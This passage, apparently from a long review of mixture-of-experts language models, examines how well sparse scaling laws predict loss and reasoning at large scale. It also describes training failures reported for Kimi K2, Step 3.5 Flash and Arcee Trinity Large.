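Sparse models still ranked above dense ones, but the trend in how much better they were did not hold. The fit to 168 models was fairly good and gave no sign that the trend would fail.

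### One prediction worked through

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best dense model for a budget of 10²² operations has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. The size term in its predicted loss is 30.36 / (18.8 × 10⁹)^0.1817 = 0.413, and the data term is 53.98 / (88.6 × 10⁹)^0.1965 = 0.381. Adding the floor to these terms gives a predicted loss of 2.16.

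The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. Its size term is slightly worse, at 0.445, but its data term is only 0.261, and the predicted loss is 2.07. A dense model would need about 3.5 times the budget to reach that loss.

At a budget of 10²⁰, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.9, so the advantage of experts grows with scale when measured in computation. When measured in loss, it shrinks from about 0.12 to 0.09, because the curves flatten and each further reduction of 0.01 takes more computation.

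To test their law, Ludziejewski and colleagues held out the 30 runs with the lowest loss. The typical error was 0.004 and the largest was 0.018, both small next to a gap of 0.09. However, they also used those runs to choose among candidate fits, so the test was not fully independent. The sparse model in the example would have about 266 billion total parameters, while the largest model they trained had 5 billion. Training it would take about 19 times as much compute as their most compute-intensive run.

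The laws also give different sizes for the advantage. At 10²⁰ operations, Krajewski and colleagues put it at a factor of 20, against 2.9 here. Their models had twice as many experts' worth of parameters and finer experts, which accounts for some of the difference. Tian and colleagues, whose own factors were mostly below 10, suggest that the earlier study's use of the same training settings for every budget also contributed. A laboratory therefore cannot take its actual saving from another laboratory's law, even at the same scale.

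### Sparsity at the level of K2 and K3

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied sparsity at Apple. They defined *S* as the share of experts that a token does not use, so a sparsity of 50 in the sense used here corresponds to *S* = 0.98. Their law was

*L* = *a* / *N*^α + *b* / *D*^β + *c* / (1 − *S*)^λ + *d* / ((1 − *S*)^δ *N*^γ) + *e*

where *N* is total parameters, *e* is the floor, and the other letters are fitted coefficients. The exponent λ came out negative, so the third term falls as sparsity rises. The fourth term works against it. The exponents δ and γ are almost equal, at about 0.16, and (1 − *S*) × *N* is roughly the number of active parameters, so this term grows when the model has fewer of them.

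For budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, sparser models always reached a lower loss, provided that the total size could grow freely. This held even for the sparsest models, with *S* = 0.98, but the formula predicted their loss poorly. Abnar and colleagues left these models out of the fit, and the formula explained 68% of the variation in their loss, compared with 99% among the models it was fitted to. Kimi K2, at a sparsity of 48, and K3, at 56, are also at about *S* = 0.98.

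Tian and colleagues went further in sparsity, training over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. Instead of the loss, they predicted the "efficiency leverage", which is the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. Their law was

EL = *Â*^(α + β log *G* + γ (log *G*)²), with α = *a* + *d* log *C*

*C* is the training budget, and *Â* is the share of experts active for each token, including shared experts, plus a correction of about 0.016. Since *Â* is below 1, a more negative exponent means a greater saving. The fitted *d* is negative, so the saving grows with the budget. The terms in *G* make the saving greatest at a particular granularity.

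Take a model with 3.1% of its experts active, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²². The exponent comes to −0.649 and *Â* to 0.0473, so the leverage is 0.0473^−0.649, or about 7.2. (The bases of the logarithms are not stated; base 10 for *C* and base 2 for *G* reproduce the published prediction of more than 7.)

The loss kept falling as the share of experts used shrank to 0.8%, the lowest share tested. K3 uses about 2% of its experts, counting the shared ones, so experiments on small models have covered its level of sparsity, but nobody has run a comparison at its size.

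### Granularity

The early finding that finer experts always help has held up less well. Tian and colleagues found that as experts became finer, loss first fell and then rose, and was lowest at a granularity of around 12 for every compute budget they tested. Their definition of granularity gives half the value that Krajewski and colleagues' does for the same experts, so their 12 is 24 on the older scale. The main runs by Krajewski and colleagues in 2024 stopped at 16, so the two teams may have measured different parts of the same curve. Krajewski and colleagues also saw loss rise at a granularity of 64 in a narrow model, where the router had more parameters than the experts it activated.

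Two other comparisons reached opposite results. Jiang and colleagues, as described in the previous section, found that more and smaller experts performed better. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares 128 experts, eight of them chosen, with 256 experts, sixteen of them chosen, so sparsity is the same. With total parameters and data also equal, 128 experts performed consistently better across model and dataset sizes. Both results could hold if performance improves with the number of experts up to some point and then declines, and the two comparisons fall on different sides of that point.

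The turning point also depends on load balancing. Tian and colleagues found that coarser experts worked best when the load was poorly balanced. A developer who copies the number 12 from a small, well-balanced model is assuming that the large one will be equally well balanced.

### Did the large models test the laws?

A large model can test a scaling law only if its results could have counted against the law. Ling-mini-beta, the pilot model that Tian and colleagues trained, meets this standard. It has 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. They also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needs just over seven times as much computation per token. Both models were trained on the same trillion tokens.

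If the predicted leverage of more than 7 was right, the two models should have finished with about the same loss, and over the last 100 billion tokens their losses differed by only about 0.01. If the dense model's loss falls with computation about as steeply as in the joint law, that difference corresponds to about 15% of its computation, so a leverage of 4 or 12 would have been easy to tell from 7. The sparse model also did slightly better on average across benchmarks.

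This is the best check on any of these laws, but it is limited. The pilot used about 17 times the compute of the largest runs behind the formula, but it did not test extrapolation to larger models, because the series already included models with 28 billion parameters. K3 has 160 times as many parameters as the pilot.

In an earlier, more modest test, Clark and colleagues trained a model with 64 experts and a base size of 7 billion parameters, over five times the largest base size in their main series. It clearly beat a dense model of the same base size. They had changed some training settings, so the run could not test the law's numerical predictions, but it did show that routing still helped. Zoubeirou a Mayaki cites a 2025 study by Krajewski and others, which extended fine-grained models beyond 50 billion parameters, as further evidence that MoE models can match or exceed dense ones with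 comparable or less active compute.

The Kimi Team designed Kimi K2 using its own sparsity law, which predicted that a sparsity of 48 would reduce training compute by a factor of 1.69 compared with a sparsity of 8. There was no second full-size run for comparison, so the law was not tested at that size.

Tian and colleagues, working at another company with different data, provide some support for the Kimi Team's choice. For the same two sparsities, their formula gives a saving of about 2.0 at 10²⁰ operations and 2.4 at 10²². The ranking matches the Kimi Team's, although the size of the saving differs. But both series are small, so their agreement does not show that the ranking holds at a trillion parameters.

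The same goes for A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, whose developers sized it from published laws.

At K2's training budget of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives their pilot's design a leverage of about 13. Checking that number directly is impractical because it would take a dense run with thirteen times K2's compute. A test requiring less compute would be to record the expected loss before a large run and publish it with the measured loss. That would test the predicted value for one design, but not the ranking of designs.

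K2 also differs from the models behind these laws in how long it was trained, at about 475 tokens per active parameter. Ludziejewski and colleagues declined to apply their law at a ratio of 414 because it was outside the range of their data, and they noticed that the law fit heavily overtrained models less well. Developers often train a model past the optimal point for a given training budget because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Tian and colleagues allowed for this by training on over three times the optimal number of tokens, so their law is more relevant to K2.

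Even the optimal amount of training data is uncertain at this scale. At 3 × 10²⁰ operations, Tian and colleagues' formula gives 58 billion tokens and Wan and colleagues' gives 50 billion. At K2's compute budget, they give 5.3 trillion and 3.4 trillion, a proportionally larger gap.

### Which rankings of designs hold

The most dependable ranking is that more experts give a lower loss when active computation is fixed and memory is not a constraint. This held in all the series described here, although the 2022 law predicted that it would eventually stop holding.

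If memory is limited, the ranking can reverse as the budget grows. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. With 10²¹ operations it is 32 or more, with 10²² it is 16, with 10²³ it is 8, and with 10²⁴ a dense model is best. When the total size cannot grow, a developer with a large budget does better to use more of the parameters for each token. Abnar and colleagues found the same in their curves: for a fixed total size, a larger budget generally favoured less sparsity. (One line in their summary states the reverse.)

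This is consistent with the move towards sparser designs among the largest models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports, based on 446 experiments, that the best share of active parameters falls as total size grows. Moonshot AI could let K3's total parameter count grow because it expects people to run the model on 64 or more accelerators. A small company that has to fit its model on one processor would be wrong to copy K3's sparsity, and it has good reason to worry about a recommendation that came from a small training budget.

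The best settings for several smaller design choices also change with scale. Tian and colleagues found that shared experts should make up about 17% of the active experts at budgets up to 10²⁰ operations and about 8% above that. Replacing the first few MoE layers with dense ones did not help at 10¹⁸ operations, but at 3 × 10²⁰ it worked best to replace two or three layers out of sixty. Both choices had a tiny effect on efficiency.

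*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the best split of computation between attention and experts changes with both budget and sparsity. Tian and colleagues found little difference in loss when attention took between 20% and 50% of computation. Both findings can hold, because the best split can change even if missing it raises the loss only slightly.

Wan and colleagues provide the broadest support for this kind of tolerance. They trained over 670 models with 288 experts, eight of them chosen for each token, on budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They varied computation per token, active parameters and total parameters, then searched for the best width. As the budget grew, a wider range of designs came close to the lowest loss. If that continues, choosing a slightly wrong design from small experiments will raise the loss less in a large model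 than in a small one.

They also found that the ranking of designs barely depended on width. For ten combinations of computation, active parameters and total parameters, they compared the ranking at a mid-range width with the ranking at each combination's best width. The rank correlation was 0.976, where 1 means an identical order. The main check used 144 runs at the smallest budget, 10¹⁸, and they ran further checks at other scales. This shows that researchers can skip most widths when they search for a design, but not that the order stays the same as the budget rises. Their largest budget was about one ten-thousandth of K2's.

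The gaps between routing methods can also change with model size. In the 2022 series, the method trained by reinforcement learning was nearly as good as the best one in small models but fell behind in larger ones. A team that had tested only the small models might have concluded that the two methods were equally good. Clark and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a new routing method should compare it with older ones at several model sizes and numbers of experts.

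## Controlled training series: from loss to knowledge and reasoning

Loss is only loosely related to the abilities people use language models for, such as looking up facts, solving problems and writing programs, so even a perfect prediction of loss would not be enough to determine what a model can do. The relationship may be even looser for sparse models, because a developer can give them more capacity to store facts without increasing the computation per token.

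### Why equal loss can hide different skills

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Suppose one token in ten depends on knowing a fact, such as the name of a capital city, and another one in ten depends on reasoning, such as working out a sum. One model's loss falls by 0.5 on the fact tokens, and another's falls by 0.5 on the reasoning tokens. Both averages fall by 0.05, so the two models count as equally good under a scaling law for loss.

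According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes, settings and architectures differ.

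Sparse models are a hard test for that finding. If recalling facts mostly takes storage and reasoning mostly takes computation, extra experts will lower the loss mainly by improving recall, and the loss will overstate how well the model reasons.

### The earlier argument: experts as storage

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, made this argument with two theorems and a series of experiments. In the first theorem, the model is given a network of points and links and has to decide whether any point is linked to both a given source and a given destination. To do this, it has to compare the source's links with the destination's. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to pack all this information into a list of numbers at the final token. If the list is too short, some information is lost before the token reaches the router, and no expert can recover it.

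The sparse model's width therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts it has. A dense model can solve the puzzle if its width equals the number of points. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so a layer with 64 experts is an eighth as wide as a dense layer with the same number of parameters. With enough experts, the sparse model becomes too narrow to solve a puzzle that a dense model with as many parameters can solve.

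The second theorem concerns memorising arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* random texts. A dense model needs roughly *n* parameters to do this. A sparse model can divide the texts among its experts, so each memorises only some of them. With the best number of experts, the number of active parameters it needs grows only as √(*nm*), where *m* is the width. For a million texts and a width of 100, the sparse model needs about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

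The first theorem covers only one layer, while real models have dozens and can write out intermediate steps, so it doesn't establish a limit on what Kimi K3 can do. Experiments on 12-layer models were consistent with both theorems. In the first experiment, models memorised invented phone books of up to three million entries. How much they could memorise depended on total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. In the second, models had to find the shortest path through networks of 50 points. Extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

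Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. Most of the sparse models had 8 to 64 experts, and two were chosen for each token. At equal total parameters, sparse models roughly matched dense ones on questions about world knowledge but did worse on commonsense and mathematics. Above 159 million parameters, sparse models also had a larger gap than dense ones between their scores on maths problems from the training data and on new problems, which suggests that they had memorised more.

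The results were milder at equal loss. Sparse models did better than dense ones on world knowledge and about as well on reasoning.

Abnar and colleagues found even less difference at equal loss. Sparsity made no clear difference to language understanding or world knowledge, and denser models were slightly better at reading comprehension. The two groups' findings on knowledge may differ partly because Abnar and colleagues count the ARC science questions as world knowledge, while Jelassi and colleagues count them as commonsense.

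### When more experts made mathematics worse

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect, in which adding experts could lower the loss but also lower the mathematics score. The models had 16 layers and followed Mixtral's design. They differed in width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), number of experts (8 to 256) and number of experts chosen per token (2 to 16), though not every combination was trained at the largest width. Every model in the main series trained with the same peak learning rate on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

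They used two tests of memory, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text), and two of reasoning, GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and its variant GSM-Plus. HellaSwag's classification is also disputed, since Jelassi and colleagues class it as commonsense reasoning.

With the width and the number of experts chosen per token fixed, adding experts always lowered the training loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K and GSM-Plus improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. The same happened in models with 32 layers, and on programming tests in a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code.

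**Active computation.** At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token did better in mathematics. The number of experts used hardly mattered when models had the same number of active parameters, so the benefit seems to come from the extra computation. Sparser models did better on all four tests when few parameters were active, but denser models did better on the two maths tests when many were active.

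**Tokens per parameter.** Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, while memory scores kept improving as that ratio fell. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts leaves each one with too little data. If each token goes to two of 8 experts, each expert trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, but with two of 128, it trains on only 2 billion.

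Every model in the series was trained on the same amount of data, so 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to a model of about 6 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show whether larger models did worse because they had too little data or for some other reason connected with their size.

One longer run shows that training past 20 tokens per parameter does no harm in itself. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model with 16 experts, two of them chosen for each token, on a trillion tokens. The model's dimensions imply about 7 billion parameters, so the longer run raised the ratio from just under 20 tokens per parameter to about 150. The model's score rose from 28% to 54% on TriviaQA and from 32% to 36% on GSM8K. The gain in mathematics was probably smaller because the longer run had eight times as many tokens overall but only about twice as many from mathematics.

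Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, close to the peak, but this is weak evidence about whether it has the right number of experts. The largest models in the series had roughly 50 billion parameters, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could favour sparser models, even for reasoning. A test at K2's size would have to vary the number of experts and the amount of data separately.

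Learning rate, like sparsity, can affect reasoning at a given training loss. In a separate experiment with 16 experts, lower learning rates gave better reasoning at the same loss, while memory scores hardly changed. The whole series used a single learning rate, which may have suited some widths and granularities better than others. But Nakamura and colleagues report that the effect of sparsity remained when they controlled for the learning rate.

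### Reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time

Developers normally improve a model's reasoning after pre-training, and this might undo the harm from having too many experts. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by training models on the GSM8K training problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They also tried using extra computation at test time, where each model answered every problem 128 times and the most common answer counted. Both methods raised scores, but the models with the most experts still did worse than those with fewer.

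The appendices make this less clear-cut. As the number of attempts increased, the decline gradually shrank in models that routed each token to eight experts but grew in models that routed each token to two. Removing GSM8K and problems derived from it from the pre-training data did not change the pattern before reinforcement learning but changed it somewhat afterward, and the paper leaves the reason to future work. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 105 steps, so the results are weak evidence about a model with as much post-training as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

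In a model trained to choose two of 128 experts, switching to four after training sometimes improved single answers, but two did best when the final answer was chosen by a vote over many attempts.

Longer answers are another way to give a sparse model more computation. Abnar and colleagues prompted models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family to solve GSM8K problems in more or fewer words. The only sparse model they tested gained more accuracy per extra word than they would have expected from dense models with as many active parameters. This suggests that longer answers may help compensate for low computation per token, though the evidence comes from only one sparse model.

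### Matching by active or by total parameters

Whether sparse models outperform dense ones also depends on what the comparison holds equal. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) shows this with three models small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. The sparse model had 21.1 million total parameters and 14.8 million active ones, and used two of its four experts for each token. One dense model matched its active parameter count and the other matched its total. All three trained on the same simple stories.

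Averaged over three random seeds, the sparse model's loss was 1.579, compared with 1.655 for the smaller dense model, which had the same number of active parameters, and 1.561 for the larger dense model, which had the same number of total parameters. The sparse model's 0.076 advantage over the smaller model grew during training, while its 0.018 disadvantage against the larger one shrank. Wael measured only loss, so the experiment does not show whether the sparse model gained more in knowledge than in reasoning.

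Comparing models with equal active parameters suits a developer who is short of computation, and comparing models with equal total parameters suits one who is short of memory. But even at equal total parameters, the result depends on how long the models train. In the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, the dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same number of tokens, so the dense models used far more computation.

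Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, instead gave sparse and dense models the same total parameters and training compute, which let the sparse models train on more tokens. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, sparse models that used about 20% of their parameters per token reached a lower loss than dense ones. The 2-billion-parameter sparse models needed 4.6 times as much data to do this. The sparse models kept their advantage in loss when Li and colleagues trained them on repeated passes over a smaller dataset.

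Their task scores are less favourable to repeated data. A 7-billion-parameter sparse model trained on fresh data beat a dense model with nearly twice the compute on 12 of 16 listed benchmarks. With repeated data, the sparse model won on only four, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The dense model's extra compute makes this a harsh comparison, but the fall in MMLU clearly shows that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in knowledge.

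| Held equal | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | Wael | Sparse model had lower loss |
| Total parameters and tokens | Wael | Dense model had slightly lower loss |
| Total parameters and tokens | Jelassi and colleagues | About equal on knowledge, dense better at reasoning |
| Total parameters and compute | Li and colleagues | Sparse models had lower loss with about 20% of parameters active |
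| Loss | Jelassi and colleagues | Sparse better on knowledge, about equal at reasoning |
| Loss | Abnar and colleagues | Little difference on most tasks, dense slightly better at reading comprehension |
| Loss | Nakamura and colleagues | Little difference on memory, more active computation better for mathematics |

At the largest scales, comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of the same total size is mostly theoretical, because a dense model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 27 times as much computation per token. The practical choice is between K3's design and one with fewer or more experts. Nakamura and colleagues compared designs with different numbers of experts at small scale.

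### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

All these comparisons need tasks that small models can at least partly do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that models below a certain size score no better than chance on some tasks, while larger ones do well. They called such abilities emergent. If they are right, a small model's failure on a task is weak evidence of whether a large one will succeed.

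Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a strict scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. If it gets each token right 80% of the time, that rises to 11%, and at 95% per token it rises to 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gives credit for each correct token would show the improvement much earlier.

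The choice of scoring rule does not explain every jump in performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some jumps remained under other scoring rules. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold.

The reply is convincing about the shape of many curves, but all-or-nothing scoring is still valid. A program that doesn't run is no use to someone who needs a working one, and an attack that requires ten correct steps fails if only nine are correct. Measuring partial success in small models is useful because scores that stay at zero may hide steady progress.

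### Predicting task scores from small models

Partial success helps only if it changes predictably with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, moved erratically or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training dataset looked better.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful, at least on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy *Q* from training compute *C*:

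−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *A* and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute halves −log *Q*, a model that scores 10% will improve to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The formula therefore allows slow progress at first, then faster progress, then a levelling off.

The formula was fitted to smaller runs and then predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was 2 percentage points, though its error on GSM8K was 5.6. Methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to a score had errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over to the second. But the fit used only models that scored at least five points above chance, so it cannot predict an ability that no small model shows.

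*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case by giving models part of the solution to make tasks easier. A larger hint raised scores in much the same way as a larger model did. The paper fitted one surface to scores across model sizes and hint levels, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no hint. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, nearly all of which failed GSM8K without hints, it predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard fit to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

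That is a thousandfold extrapolation in compute, far beyond most tests in this field. For this prediction, the hint came from a stronger model that had the full solution and influenced each token. Several training runs per budget were also important, because with only one, the average error over all the forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a model's future scores from its past ones. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

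Most of this evidence does not come from controlled tests on sparse models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues state that they did not test MoE models, and the Qwen models van Adrichem and colleagues used are all dense. The general problems, such as harsh scoring and noisy tasks, should affect sparse models too, but the formulas may not apply to them.

When Nakamura and colleagues added experts but kept the width, the number of experts chosen per token and the data fixed, training compute barely changed, yet the GSM8K score rose and then fell. A formula based only on compute would predict almost the same score for all those models, and one that always rises with total parameters would wrongly predict further gains past the peak. Predicting a sparse model's reasoning performance therefore requires at least total parameters, active parameters and training tokens as separate inputs, and a series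 of small models that varies all three.

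## Reports from large training runs: failures that appeared with size or sparsity

Researchers who make predictions from small models assume that the large model will train normally. Several large sparse models did not, at least at first, and their developers' technical reports describe what went wrong. Some of the failures had already appeared in a smaller run. Others might have appeared there if the smaller run had been as sparse or as long as the large one.

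### Runaway attention scores in Kimi K2

The attention half of a layer calculates how much each token should draw on the others. It uses two matrices to compute a query for one token and a key for another, then multiplies the query by the key to get a score. It turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to one. A score that is 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so scores in the hundreds can leave almost all the weight on a single token.

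According to *Kimi K2*, scores above 1,000 usually cause spikes in the loss and occasionally ruin a run. The Kimi Team saw scores this high in the 53-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, within about 15,000 training steps. It had seen scores grow this way more often with Muon than with AdamW.

Neither of the usual remedies suited K2. Capping the attention scores does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Rescaling every query and key to a standard length works in many models but not in K2, which stores its keys in compressed form and never computes them in full when it runs.

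Each layer of K2 has 64 attention heads, which compute scores in parallel. The team's own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks a head's query and key matrices after a training step if that head's highest score exceeds 100. If the highest score is 400, QK-Clip multiplies both matrices by √(100/400), or 0.5, which cuts the score by a factor of four because the score is a product of the two. (K2's heads share one component of their keys, which QK-Clip does not change.) The team corrected each head separately because only a few had the problem.

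In K2 itself, the highest scores fell from the limit of 100 into a lower range after about 30% of the training steps, with no change to the limit. The loss showed no spikes.

The test run worked as intended, because the failure appeared in a smaller model and the team fixed it before the expensive run. The failure also has little to do with experts, since it arises in attention and depends on the optimizer.

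### Experts that stop contributing

Researchers call an expert dead when it receives almost no tokens and so learns almost nothing. Two groups found that counting the tokens each expert receives, the obvious way to look for dead experts, can miss them.

The Chinese company StepFun trained a model with 196 billion total parameters, 11 billion of them active. The model chooses 8 of 288 routed experts and adds one shared expert. StepFun's report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), warns that experts can die while the router still sends them a normal share of tokens. These experts' outputs shrink towards zero, and their weights stop growing or decay.

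StepFun points to two causes. One is an imbalance between the shared expert and the routed experts. If the shared expert's output is too large relative to theirs, the routed experts hardly affect the result, however many tokens they process. StepFun adds that small models may learn the right balance by themselves but larger ones do so less reliably, so it recommends setting an explicit scaling factor. This is one of the few direct claims that size itself causes a failure, but StepFun gives no figures to support it. The other cause is a balancing rule that forces even loads within each small portion of a batch, which can prevent experts from specialising.

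Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure in a model with 60 billion total parameters and only about 1 billion active. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and activates 8 of 768 routed experts, a sparsity of 96. In the lowest MoE layers, the routed experts' weights shrank, in one long run to less than a tenth of their starting size. The training and validation losses kept falling, and the load figures showed no distinctive sign of the problem. When the team switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model performed almost as well as before.

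They traced the shrinking to a small constant in AdamW. Like Adam, AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so that all weights move at about the same pace. It adds the constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If a weight's typical gradient is 10⁻⁶, ε makes almost no difference, but if it is 10⁻¹⁰, ε makes the update about a hundred times too small. Weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step, continues at full strength, so the weights shrink.

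Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² or switching to Muon kept the weights at a healthy size, but the models' task scores did not improve accordingly. Jin, Li and colleagues concluded that the gradients were small because the upper layers learn early in training to work without the lowest experts, which then receive little training signal.

They made the first MoE layer predict the next token directly, so that its experts had to become useful. In a model with 180 billion parameters, they did this for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. This prevented the collapse and raised scores on two knowledge tests, by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro.

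Extreme sparsity probably makes this failure more likely, but it can't be a sufficient cause, because the higher layers were just as sparse and stayed much healthier. The failure also takes relatively little compute to reproduce. The standard 60-billion-parameter experiment trained on about 280 billion tokens and used less than a thousandth of K2's training compute.

### Activation blow-ups and rounding errors

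StepFun also saw the opposite of expert death. In the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew rapidly while those of the other experts stayed normal. The training loss looked the same throughout. StepFun found the problem by comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median.

Each expert computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them position by position, so the product is very large wherever both lists have a large number. StepFun found that very common pairs of words could push an expert toward such large products, because a single expert can learn to predict the second word almost with certainty by making its output ever larger. The Muon optimizer made this growth faster.

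The team compared two remedies with doing nothing. Shrinking the weights of the affected experts, much as QK-Clip does in attention, only delayed the explosion. Limiting the activations inside the experts kept their outputs stable. The comparison includes layer 45, the last layer of the full model, so it seems to be a rare ablation at full size. All three versions had practically the same loss, so loss alone would have given no reason to choose either remedy.

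Another failure came from rounding. The Muon optimizer evens out each matrix's update through a short series of matrix multiplications. StepFun ran a fast version of this in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, and the loss occasionally jumped and did not recover. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump. Simulations suggested that rounding errors could add up to an extreme value in rare cases. The team moved only this calculation to a slightly more precise 16-bit format, and the jumps did not return.

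Precision caused this failure, but size affects how often anyone sees it. Step 3.5 Flash has 42 MoE layers with 288 routed experts of three matrices each, so Muon processes more than 36,000 expert matrices at every step. If one matrix update in a billion went wrong (an invented rate), a model of this size would fail about once every 28,000 steps. A model with eight layers of eight experts would fail about once every 5 million steps, so a small experiment could be run many times without a failure.

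### Why more experts are harder to balance

When a layer sends each token to *k* of its *E* experts, each expert receives an average of *Tk*/*E* tokens from a batch of *T*. For a batch of one million tokens, that average is 250,000 with 2 of 8 experts chosen and about 17,900 with 16 of 896.

K2 and DeepSeek-V3 balance the load across experts by giving each expert a bias. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when it selects experts, but leaves it out when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the bias goes down by a fixed amount, typically 0.001, if the expert received more than an equal share of the tokens, and up by the same amount if it received less.

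A fixed step in the bias is too large when the loads are nearly even. Suppose an expert's scores, measured from the cutoff for selection, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the bias by 0.001 then increases the expert's load by about 1.3% when 2 of 8 experts are selected and about 2.5% when 16 of 896 are. The effect is larger in the sparser layer because the expert receives only the tokens in the thin tail of the curve, where a small shift changes the total proportionally more. The bias moves at every update unless the load is exactly right, so it keeps overshooting.

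The same step size is too small when the loads are very uneven. An expert that scores 0.2 higher than the others for every token keeps its advantage for about a hundred steps, even if its bias falls while theirs rise. During that time it can receive up to 4 times its fair share of tokens in a layer that chooses 2 of 8 experts, and up to 56 times in one that chooses 16 of 896.

A larger step would correct the second problem but worsen the first. A laboratory that tests the method on eight experts can choose from a wide range of step sizes that avoid both problems, but that range is much narrower with 896 experts.

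### The collapse of Trinity Large

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in several early training runs of a model with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, developed by the American company Arcee AI and its partners. The runs began well, with a falling loss and roughly even loads across experts. Then the loads drifted, the busiest expert's load climbed suddenly and other experts collapsed. The loss and the benchmark scores stopped improving.

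The team lowered the learning rate, stopped weight decay on some parameters and made the normalisation less sensitive to small numbers. Each change helped for a while before the collapse returned. With little time left, they made six changes at once:

- a new rule for updating the biases
- 16-bit arithmetic in place of 8-bit arithmetic in the main matrix multiplications
- a penalty on very large output scores
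- a small additional penalty on uneven loads within each text sequence
- six ordinary dense layers at the bottom of the model instead of three
- a barrier that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence.

The loads then stayed even for the rest of the 17-trillion-token run. Nobody knows which of the six changes was responsible, because the team had no time for ablations. The penalty on large output scores probably wasn't what initially fixed the problem, because a bug had set it to zero and the team introduced a much weaker version only in the middle of training.

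To address the overshooting described above, the new bias rule shrinks the step as the load approaches its target, limits the step when the load is far off, and averages over recent steps to reduce noise. Sirovatka and colleagues suspect that fixed-size steps contributed to the collapse, partly because the combined size of the bias changes in a layer grows with the number of experts. They had tested the new rule only briefly, at very small scale.

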